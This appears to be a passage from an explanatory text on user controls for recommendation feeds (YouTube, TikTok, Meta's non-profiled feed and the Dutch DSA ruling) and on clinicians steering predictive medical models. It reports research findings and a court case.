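YouTube and TikTok have far more videos than anyone could watch, so an algorithm predicts how each user would react to candidate videos and puts the most promising ones first. It uses explicit signals, which people give to express an opinion, such as liking a video, following its maker or pressing "not interested". It also uses implicit signals, which are by-products of ordinary use, such as watching to the end or scrolling past after a second. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app", and cites earlier research in which watch time and following other users had the most influence on TikTok's feed.

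A simple example shows why "not interested" can have so little effect. Suppose an app ranks videos by

score = predicted seconds of watching − 10 × number of similar videos the user recently rejected.

Suppose an app scores each video by the number of seconds it predicts a user will watch, minus 10 for each time she has pressed "not interested" on that topic. Noor has watched a lot of baking videos, and the app predicts that she will watch the next one for 45 seconds and a gardening video for 30. If she presses "not interested" on a baking video, the next one scores 35, which still beats gardening. After a second press it scores 25, and gardening comes first. But if she then watches a few cake videos to the end and the prediction rises to 60 seconds, baking scores 40 and returns to the top.

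These numbers are invented, and real systems use many more signals, with weights that the platforms mostly don't disclose. But the button works in a broadly similar way. It adds one signal to many others, and later behaviour can outweigh it, so it steers the feed rather than removing every baking video regardless of score, as a command would.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested how much YouTube's controls changed people's recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes an audit with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but the extension assigned people at random to groups for which it sent YouTube different messages:

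- a dislike
- "not interested"
- "don't recommend channel"
- a request to remove the video from the watch history
- nothing at all.

A sixth group did not get the button. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, uses data from December 2021 to June 2022. In that time, 6,147 people rejected a total of 30,314 videos.

The comparison group had a placebo button that sent nothing to YouTube. These people also picked out videos they disliked, so a difference between the groups should come from the message that YouTube received.

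To decide whether a new recommendation was too similar to a rejected video, Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person. For example, if someone rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes, the pair counted as a bad recommendation. Twenty-four research assistants from the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs. Mozilla used their judgements to train a machine learning model to estimate the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

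The table gives results for pairs that the assistants checked and that had a high risk of being similar. The rates come from Tubefilter (2022) and the reductions from Mozilla.

| Message the button sent | Bad recommendations | Share prevented, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
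| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

These rates are far higher than those in people's ordinary feeds. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a modeled rate of about 2.3 percent across all pairs when no message was sent to YouTube. At that rate, about 23 of the next 1,000 recommendations after someone rejected a video would resemble it. If the buttons prevent the same share of these recommendations, "not interested" would reduce the number to about 20, a drop few people would notice, and "don't recommend channel" would reduce it to about 13.

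"Don't recommend channel" is the most like a command of the four controls, so a user would reasonably expect the channel to disappear. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4 percent of later recommendations when the button sent no feedback, and about 0.1 percent when it sent "Don't recommend channel." That is a large reduction, but some videos still appeared, even within a week. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had returned to the channel themselves, for example through a search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

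The buttons worked slightly better on YouTube's home page than in the sidebar next to a video, possibly because sidebar recommendations can be based heavily on the video now playing, which leaves less room for earlier feedback. The buttons' effect did not clearly fade with time and was about as large more than four weeks after a rejection as in the first week.

### YouTube's objection

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to part of Mozilla's measure. Someone who presses "not interested" on a political speech may be tired of the speaker but still want election news, yet Mozilla would count recommending a similar speech by someone else as a failure. Mozilla accepts that a single press perhaps should not suppress a whole topic, and that what people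 watch afterwards may justify similar recommendations.

But the objection does not explain why videos from a rejected channel kept appearing. It also shows how unclear the button's label is. "Not interested" could refer to the video, its maker or its subject, and people who mean the subject have no way of knowing that YouTube does not interpret it that way. Some people have good reasons to avoid a whole subject. In one of the pairs that Mozilla published, a volunteer rejected live webcams from the war in Ukraine, and YouTube then recommended a video about the transport of dead soldiers.

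### Trial and error

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the extension and interviewed five of them. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3 percent felt their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6 percent felt they had, and 23.0 percent reported mixed results, according to Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'*. The participants were volunteers, many of whom probably joined because they were already annoyed with YouTube, so these percentages do not apply to all YouTube users.

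Like the drivers with their folk theories, these users worked out their own rules for influencing a system they could not inspect. Some searched for good videos and watched them, hoping YouTube would recommend similar ones. Others set up separate accounts, or closed the browser tab when an unwanted video appeared. A few avoided even moving the mouse over a video. One person logged out to watch Super Bowl adverts and logged back in afterwards.

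Several people avoided videos they wanted to see. One worried that clicking on a video would bring politically extreme recommendations, and another avoided interesting subjects because YouTube would then show too much of them. This gave them some control over their feeds, but they missed videos they would have enjoyed. It would also have given YouTube's algorithm misleading data, since an algorithm cannot easily tell whether someone avoids a subject out of boredom or caution.

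About a quarter of the people with mixed results said that unwanted videos went away and then gradually returned. This and the finding that the buttons' effect did not fade can both be true. If a button prevents only a small share of similar videos, the rest will keep appearing, and people who thought the button had worked will think that it has stopped working. One volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos in the same style, including ones about a dad who drank a lava lamp and a gamer who drank 12 energy drinks.

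Mozilla's button let people give feedback on a recommendation with one click, whereas YouTube's own controls take at least two. People with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people without it. This difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made it too uncertain. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times in total, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The button did not noticeably change how much people watched. People therefore use a control more when it is easier to use, although each press of Mozilla's button sent YouTube the same weak signals as YouTube's own controls.

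### TikTok's app under controlled conditions

Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts for their 2026 audit of TikTok because real people watch different things after pressing a button, which makes the button's effect hard to isolate. They ran the accounts in the mobile app because about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices and most earlier audits had used the website.

The researchers' main innovation was a way to copy an account's history. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. In a test, the copies received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then make accounts with the same history behave differently and compare their feeds.

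They chose three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting, and ran the experiment five times for each. A language model decided from the text attached to each video whether it was on the topic, and agreed with human raters in at least 94 percent of cases. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others.
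2. Copies of this account showed that they had lost interest. Some skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested".
3. Half of the copies carried on as before, while the other half went back to watching the topic.

The feed adapted quickly to the first account's interests. During the first phase, cooking made up 44.5 percent of its videos in the cooking runs, betting made up 44.5 percent in the betting runs, and fitness made up 38 percent in the fitness runs. For accounts that had shown no interest in these topics, the figures were 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent each for betting and fitness.

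Kaplan and colleagues first tested the controls in a smaller experiment on one topic, cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that for an account with no history. Each account that used the button saw only nine or ten cooking videos out of 200, so about ten presses were enough to produce this result. These accounts watched the videos before rejecting them, so pressing the button must have had more effect than watching.

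In the full experiment, both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference.

This result is hard to compare with the much smaller effect, 11 percent, that Mozilla measured for the button of the same name on YouTube. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months, on any subject, and otherwise watched whatever they liked. The TikTok accounts rejected every video on one subject in a row. YouTube's button might also have a large effect when used that way, and TikTok's might have hardly any when pressed only once.

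### When an old interest returns

In the third phase, the researchers tested what happens when an account starts watching a topic again. They counted a relapse when that account got significantly more videos on the topic than its copy that kept rejecting or skipping them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
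| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button therefore had a more lasting effect than skipping, though the differences between topics are uncertain because each topic had five runs. A relapse is sometimes appropriate. If a person has taken up cooking again, the feed should show cooking videos again. But TikTok receives the same signal when a person trying to give up gambling watches a betting video in a weak moment, and that person would not want the app to treat this as a change of mind.

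Two hundred short videos may be only an evening or two of use, so the experiment does not show how much of a rejection's effect remains after a month. The accounts also did not replace the old interest with a new one, as most people would, and people are rarely as persistent as a program. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results do not contradict users who report that the button did nothing for them. A change can be statistically significant and still be smaller than a person expects. Even the best result only returned the feed to roughly what a stranger would see. For cooking, this was still about one video in twenty, which may be too many for someone with an eating disorder, though not for someone who is just bored with recipes.

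Many users may never try the button. In the app, it appears only after a long press on the video or in the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for a control that lets people see less of something.

### Why satisfaction is poor evidence

A 2018 experiment suggests that if a platform asked users whether a control had improved their feed, instead of running an audit, the answers would be misleading. In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed people a social media feed with control settings, some of which worked and some of which had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

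Vaccaro and colleagues tested a slider labelled "popularity", including a placebo version that shuffled the posts. Users can't easily tell from the results whether such a control works, since a random selection of posts will include a few popular ones. With both working and placebo controls, people easily found explanations for posts that did not fit the setting, and they often blamed themselves when the feed was not what they expected. Users who blame themselves have little reason to complain to the platform, so a broken control could go unreported for a long time.

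The size of the effect is uncertain. In 2018, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that Vaccaro also worked on. The researchers randomly gave 762 American adults a Twitter feed with no setting, a working popularity slider, a placebo slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Participants browsed for 60 seconds. A slider raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on the same scale, and the true effect could be zero.

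The average effect was small partly because only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did seem to have felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not their slider worked. Ignoring the slider or pressing the swap button had no such benefit, which suggests that a placebo works only if people expect an improvement. Smaller follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little effect on average.

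The 2018 result may have been larger because participants saw only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new ones, so even the placebo gave them more to read. In the newer experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling.

Even so, the newer experiment is equally strong evidence against using satisfaction to test whether a control works. The working slider made people hardly any happier than the placebo did, so nobody could have told from their ratings which slider worked. People can also underrate a control that does work. A TikTok user who still gets one cooking video in twenty may call the button useless even though it has removed most of the cooking videos.

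### Compass, a system that asks people what they want

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) observe in *Compass* that people often watch things they would not choose on reflection. An algorithm that learns mainly from behaviour will therefore drift away from what they say they want. Most people don't bother to correct it with buttons such as "not interested", which requires noticing the drift, remembering the buttons and pressing them dozens of times to express a general wish, such as fewer video game clips.

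Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. It works in several steps:

1. The user writes down a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid".
2. Compass drafts a list of the kinds of video that this covers.
3. When it is unsure whether a video fits, it asks the user during browsing, and adjusts the list to the answer.
4. It also suggests new preferences. For example, someone who watches several video game clips and then dislikes one may get a suggestion to avoid them.
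5. From time to time, it shows a summary of what the user has been watching and what it has changed.

Compass then changes the feed in two ways. It inserts and removes videos on the page, which immediately overrides YouTube's selection. It also steers later recommendations by converting the preference the user stated in words into simulated signals, which it sends to YouTube as if the user had been watching that kind of video.

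Fifteen people tested Compass for ten days. Some used the full system, while the others used a version that required them to enter preferences and start the realignment of the feed themselves.

| | Full system | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
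| Ease of use, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One change among seven people would give an average of 0.14. The people without prompts had nearly the same tools and rated them equally easy to use, but some forgot the system was there. On average, they each started the simulated signals fewer than two times. Finding a control once is therefore not enough if people must remember to return to it.

The study is small and short, and its participants knew they were trying out a new system. People may tire of the prompts after a few months, as they do of most notifications. The share of wanted videos may have risen partly because users broadened their preferences. In the researchers' example, a user who likes science facts adds facts about culture and history, after which more videos count as wanted. Compass is a browser extension, so it cannot help people who watch in the mobile app. YouTube could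 presumably learn to ignore its simulated signals.

Another advantage of immediate changes to the page is that people can see them. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Larger sets did not necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check and repair the result mattered more than the number of controls. Participants used broad controls to set a direction, buttons on individual posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. This suggests that one improved "not interested" button could not do all three jobs.

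### The Digital Services Act and the feed that kept resetting

Facebook and Instagram users could switch to a feed without profiling, meaning one that does not use data about them to predict what they would like. The effect of this control was much easier to describe, since such a feed may show the latest posts first, which anyone can check by looking at the dates. But the option was hard to find in parts of the apps, and the choice did not last.

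The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has three articles that bear on this:

- Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, which are designs that mislead people or get in the way of a free choice.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain how they rank content. If users can choose between rankings, the means of choosing and changing must be directly and easily accessible.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommendation system.

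The law does not require the option without profiling to be the default, so people get it only if they look for it.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to respect users' choice of feed. When talks failed, it sued Meta in Amsterdam. It used a fast procedure for provisional orders because the Dutch parliamentary elections on 29 October 2025 were approaching.

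According to Golunova's (2025) summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October that the option was not directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, on Facebook's home page, or in either platform's Reels section of short videos. Meta already did better in the comments sections, where users could press "For you" or "Latest" directly, and the court treated this as a model.

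A separate problem was that users who had chosen the feed without profiling got the profiled one back when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning that choosing the other feed takes a deliberate action, which people do not deliberately undo by moving to another part of the app. The court also reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, and it therefore treated the reset as a dark pattern.

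The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. Meta had to preserve their choice of feed when they moved around the platform or closed it, and make the option directly and easily accessible in the places listed above. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary, also treats access and persistence as separate requirements.

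### What Meta contested and changed

Meta argued that any order should apply only until the elections, but also that complying within two weeks was impossible because the work would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent, but they don't support Fabbri's conclusion that Meta did not intend to comply at all, since lawyers often argue one position in case another fails. Meta did benefit from the delay, though. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) had suspended the order on 28 October 2025 until the end of the year, so the elections took place with the old design. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although it had said it needed at least six. About 4 percent of users were not due to see the changes until mid-March because of technical faults.

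By the hearing in January, Meta had withdrawn the parts of its appeal that disputed the breach. It still disagreed with that finding but said it would contest it in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether the case was urgent and whether the two-week deadline was reasonable. In its judgment of 10 March 2026, the appeal court held that a claim to stop an ongoing breach of the DSA is urgent by nature, with or without an election. The court accepted that two weeks had not been realistic but otherwise upheld the order.

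It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, because the old maximum gave a company of Meta's size too little reason to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

In Instagram's iPhone app, people reach the feed without profiling through a small "v" next to "For You". Bits of Freedom argued that users would not understand this, but the court rejected this argument because it found it plausible enough that they would recognise the symbol for a drop-down menu. A usability test that asked a hundred Instagram users to switch feeds and counted how many opened the menu would be better evidence.

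Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions, but neither court ruled on this because the organisation had not attached a specific claim to it. Losing those functions could lead people to switch back, even if the option is easy to find and stays switched on.

The table compares this control with the two "not interested" buttons.

| Control | Finding it | Effect | Persistence |
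|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" on YouTube | In a three-dot menu, at least two clicks away | Prevented 11% of similar videos | No clear decline after four weeks |
| "Not interested" on TikTok | Long press or "Share" menu | Cut cooking videos from 30.5% to 4.75% of the feed | Topic returned in 5 of 15 runs after accounts watched it again |
| Feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, before the ruling | Hard to find on several screens | Replaced the profiled feed | Lost on reopening the app |

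Fixing one problem with a control does not fix the others. Mozilla's one-click button made feedback easier to give but did not increase its effect on YouTube's recommendations. If Meta had only moved its option to a better place, people would have found it more often, but their choice would still have been reset the next time they opened the app.

The ruling applies only in the Netherlands and may not be final. Fabbri reports that Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and that Bits of Freedom made the appeal public on 21 May 2026. The Supreme Court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If it rules for Meta, the old design could return.

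Fabbri also asks whether people will use the control now that it works. The European Commission does not seem to know either, since in August 2025 it sought outside experts to study, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Figures from before the change would be a poor guide, because users who wanted that feed had to choose it again at every visit and may have given up. It would be better to compare how many people keep the feed in the Netherlands with how many use it in neighbouring countries where the choice still resets.

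## Healthcare experts who steer a predictive model

A doctor who thinks a model's prediction for one patient is wrong can disregard it. If the predictions are wrong for every patient over age 100, the doctor has to catch each case separately, and colleagues who don't know about the fault will keep following the model. Correcting the model fixes all these cases at once, but a mistaken change also affects all of them.

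Few doctors or nurses can reprogram a model, so researchers have built tools that let them change it in other ways:

- They can choose which patients' records and which measurements the model learns from.
- They can edit how much one feature, such as age, adds to the predicted risk.
- They can correct an intermediate finding, such as a bone spur on an x-ray, from which the model works out its answer.

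Changes to the data or to a feature's effect steer the model, while correcting a finding usually changes the answer for one patient only.

The idea behind these tools predates most of the models. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the rules a system learns from its user form a kind of program, which the user may need to debug. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype that, unlike a "not interested" button, explained each prediction and let users explain their corrections. Participants' understanding of the system rose by 52 percent, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

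### Editing the effect of age

Additive models, like the one that forecast bike rentals, are the easiest to edit, because each feature's contribution can be changed separately. When the outcome is yes or no, the model converts the sum of the contributions, called the score s, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that draws each input's contribution to a prediction as a curve the user can drag, flatten or smooth. A physician and three researchers used it on a model that predicted who would die of pneumonia. The contribution of age rose through old age and then plunged at 100, so the oldest patients got about the same score for age as people 30 years younger. The training data included very few people of that age, and those few may have been unusually robust. Physicians feared that the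 dip would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised that part of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients.

In a similar example with invented numbers, age contributes 0.5 for patients in their late nineties and 0.1 for those over 100, and the edit raises the 0.1 to 0.5.

| Patient | Score from everything else | Risk before the edit | Risk after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
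| Ms Cole, 97 | −1.6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Mrs Ahmed, 102 | −1.6 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Mr Brandt, 103 | −0.2 | 47.5% | 57.4% |

The edit adds 0.4 to the score of every future patient over age 100 and leaves younger patients' scores unchanged. Mr Brandt's predicted risk rises more than Mrs Ahmed's because a given change in score has the largest effect on probabilities near 50 percent. If the hospital acts only on risks above 50 percent, the edit changes its decision about him but not about her.

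In the real model, the edit affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000 and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. The 28 were disproportionately women, because women live longer. GAM Changer displays these effects during editing, which helps because someone looking at a curve for age may not be thinking about sex.

The edit therefore made the model slightly worse by the usual measure, accuracy on past patients, but that measure is a poor test of some edits. The same model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because people with asthma had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might withhold the care that had kept these patients alive. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model. Testing on past records can't show the benefit of this edit, because the patients in those records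 did get the care.

Editing a single curve may also leave part of a fault in place, because many additive models include extra terms for pairs of features, and these can contain the same mistake. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, found this in a model of earthquake damage. Very shallow groundwater wrongly lowered the model's predicted risk, because only two of the 21 training sites with such groundwater had suffered the damage. They had to correct both the groundwater curve and the terms pairing groundwater with other features, which reduced accuracy by 4 to 5 percent.

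Users can instead choose among many models that predict about equally well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method that searches these for a model with the curve the user wants. If none has it, the user gets the closest match, which may still contain part of the unwanted jump. This approach protects accuracy, but it would not solve the asthma problem if every accurate model had learned the same pattern.

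Experts may also disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense because these applicants had little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another participant worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked to a model. The tool keeps a history of edits and lets users undo them, but it cannot determine whether an edit is justified.

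### A diabetes model and 74 healthcare experts

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared two ways of steering a model through its training data. The 74 participants, recruited online, were doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers, some still in training. All had cared for people with diabetes, and 60 were in their twenties. The model predicted type 2 diabetes in women from features such as glucose level, blood pressure, age and number of pregnancies. Its training data had obvious flaws, including many measurements recorded as zero.

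The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to each form of steering:

- In the manual group, participants chose which features the model would use and set upper and lower limits for each. A nurse who knew that no living patient has a blood pressure of zero could exclude those records.
- In the automated group, participants saw problems that the software had found in the data, with charts of the data before and after correction. They could choose which corrections to apply but couldn't edit the data themselves.

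Both groups had the same dashboard explaining the model and its data. They had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly. The researchers measured accuracy and effort. Before and after the task, they also gave participants a trust questionnaire and tested their understanding of the system.

| Measure | Manual steering | Automated steering | Comparison of the groups |
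|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final model | 84% of participants improved it | 67% improved it | Manual higher, p < .001 |
| Share of attempts that improved accuracy | 71% | 51% | Manual higher, p = .005 |
| Change in trust | Not significant, p = .79 | Not significant, p = .40 | No significant difference, p = .896 |
| Change in tested understanding | Significant rise, p = .019 | Rise not significant, p = .093 | No significant difference, p = .68 |

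The last row does not show that manual steering teaches people more. Each p-value comes from comparing a group with its own earlier scores, so although .019 and .093 are on opposite sides of the usual .05 threshold, the two gains may be almost the same size. If both gains had the same standard error, a measure of their uncertainty, the p-values would correspond to gains of roughly 2.35 and 1.68 standard errors. The difference between the gains would be 0.67 in the same units, and its own standard error would be √2, or about 1.41. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the gains directly and got a similar p-value, .68.

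With 37 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in trust or understanding, so these results don't show that the groups were the same. They do give some evidence that the many extra clicks needed for manual steering did not badly damage trust.

The result for accuracy is clearer, but accuracy was also the goal participants had been given. Someone who removed a misleading but predictive pattern, like the one for asthma, would have counted as failing. Participants could also raise accuracy for some patients while lowering it for others. If an age limit removed everyone over 60 from the training data, the model might do better with younger women but would have no comparable data for a 70-year-old. A stricter test would use complete records from another hospital, including patients outside the limits participants had set.

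Some participants worried about this kind of harm. One wrote that "there is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly", and others became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. But people in both groups valued being able to configure the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest combining manual and automated steering, requiring approval from colleagues, and letting people restore an earlier version. These are sensible precautions, though the study did not test them.

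The explanations people see before they make a change probably matter too. In *EXMOS* (2024), an earlier study of a similar diabetes system, healthcare experts got little practical help from explanations of the model as a whole. Explanations of the training data helped more, particularly with understanding what had changed after an edit, and combining the two worked best.

### Asking developers to make the change

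Clinicians can also steer a model indirectly, by telling its developers what to change. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) reports that six of the 12 stroke clinicians who reviewed a model suggested also training a version with clinical cut-off points, which would be closer to how clinicians think. The developers then built one. This takes much longer than clicking a control, but the suggestion goes through a technical check before it affects patients.

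Clinicians' advice does not always produce a better model. In Qin, Ye and colleagues' *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026), physicians helped select the features for a model that detects delirium, a state of acute confusion, from hospital records. In the final six months of data, this model found 73 percent of cases, while a version with software-selected features found 65 percent. But across ten six-month periods, the software-selected version had a higher average score, 0.75 against 0.70, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The physicians' version was much more consistent, which a hospital might reasonably prefer.

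### Correcting what the model thinks it sees

Image models don't usually have a curve for age that a doctor can edit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed splitting such a model into two parts. For a knee x-ray, the first part estimates concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part grades the arthritis using only those estimates. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that estimate, and the model recalculates the grade.

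When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing wrong concepts with the right ones, accuracy rose substantially. Human experts have not matched this gain. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each with a model's help. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to concepts. These changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses did not improve. The clinicians who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the others. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Furby and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model may weight concepts differently from a dermatologist, so correcting one can have no effect or the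 wrong effect.

A much larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), gave ordinary people easier tasks. In it, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 others tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right about 80 percent of the items.

| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
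|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

People who could correct the concepts did hardly better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could make corrections never did. In the sparrow task, those who made corrections got 86 percent right, significantly more than people who saw only the model's answer. The people who made corrections may have been more motivated to begin with, although Bogani and colleagues note that excluding those who made none did not produce such a difference in the email task.

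Participants were good at choosing what to correct, changing 33 percent of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5 percent of the right ones. In Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, people changed the worst forecasts no more often than the rest. They could not look up a student's future test score, whereas participants here could check the picture to see whether a bird had a striped chest. For emails, where the concepts included vaguer qualities such as time pressure, the gap was smaller, at 22 against 9 percent. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups that had the model's help. But in both tasks, people who had corrected concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice than those who saw only the model's answer. They may have been better informed, because they had seen its mistakes.

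These corrections normally disappear after one case, so a radiologist may have to remove the same false bone spur every week. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores each correction and applies it again to similar images. In a test with simulated corrections, the model's accuracy at identifying birds rose from 65 to 69 percent. The threshold for similarity is difficult to set, because the memory is almost never used if it is too strict, and if it is too loose, the model will erase real bone spurs because a radiologist once removed a false one.

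### Learning from clinicians' overrides

Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of medication alerts, depending on the study, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose using clinicians' overrides as training data, so that overriding the system for one patient would also steer it for later ones.

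For this, the system would have to record:

- the patient's condition as the system saw it, and its recommendation
- whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation, and what they did instead
- who the clinician was and how their organisation works, including how it is paid
- what happened to the patient afterwards.

The action that the clinician took instead is essential. Suppose the system recommends 10 mg of a heart drug and the doctor rejects it. The doctor may have prescribed 5 mg, chosen another drug, referred the patient to a cardiologist or decided that no treatment was needed. If the doctor chose 5 mg, the system was nearly right, while a decision not to treat means it was far off. The mathematics also needs both options. In simplified form, the probability that a clinician prefers action a to recommendation r is

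1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(a) − V(r)])),

where V is the value of an action for that patient and β is the weight given to the clinician's judgement. A bare rejection leaves a unknown, so there is no second value to compare with V(r).

Even a complete record can mislead. A system might recommend a second blood pressure drug for Mr Ito, who tells his doctor he has not been taking the first. The doctor sensibly leaves the prescription unchanged and talks to him about the tablets he already has. If the chart omits this conversation, it shows only high blood pressure and a rejected recommendation. A model trained on it may stop recommending the second drug for patients with the same readings who do take their tablets.

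Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by their cause:

| Cause | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine | The information it holds about patients |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor thinks the drug is unsuitable | Its ranking of treatments |
| Workflow | There is no time to discuss the drug today | Nothing |
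| Local protocol | A cardiologist must approve the drug first | Its information about the clinic's rules |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse has never started a patient on the drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

The last cause could gradually lead the system to drop good advice. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients elsewhere because they have never started a patient on the recommended drug. A system that counted every decision equally would learn to recommend referral. If each experienced clinician's decision counted five times as much, the 15 experienced clinicians who accepted the drug would outweigh the others by 75 to 35. The system could then keep recommending the drug and give less experienced staff a checklist for starting it safely.

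But clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the causes. It also estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well its own model predicts their decisions. A doctor who is right when the model is wrong could therefore look unskilled, and the system would discount the overrides most useful for correcting it. Singh and colleagues propose checking the model against patients' outcomes, which would help but is difficult. A patient hospitalized after a referral may have been sicker from the start, and nobody sees what the rejected drug would have done. Researchers had the same difficulty with defendants whom judges had detained.

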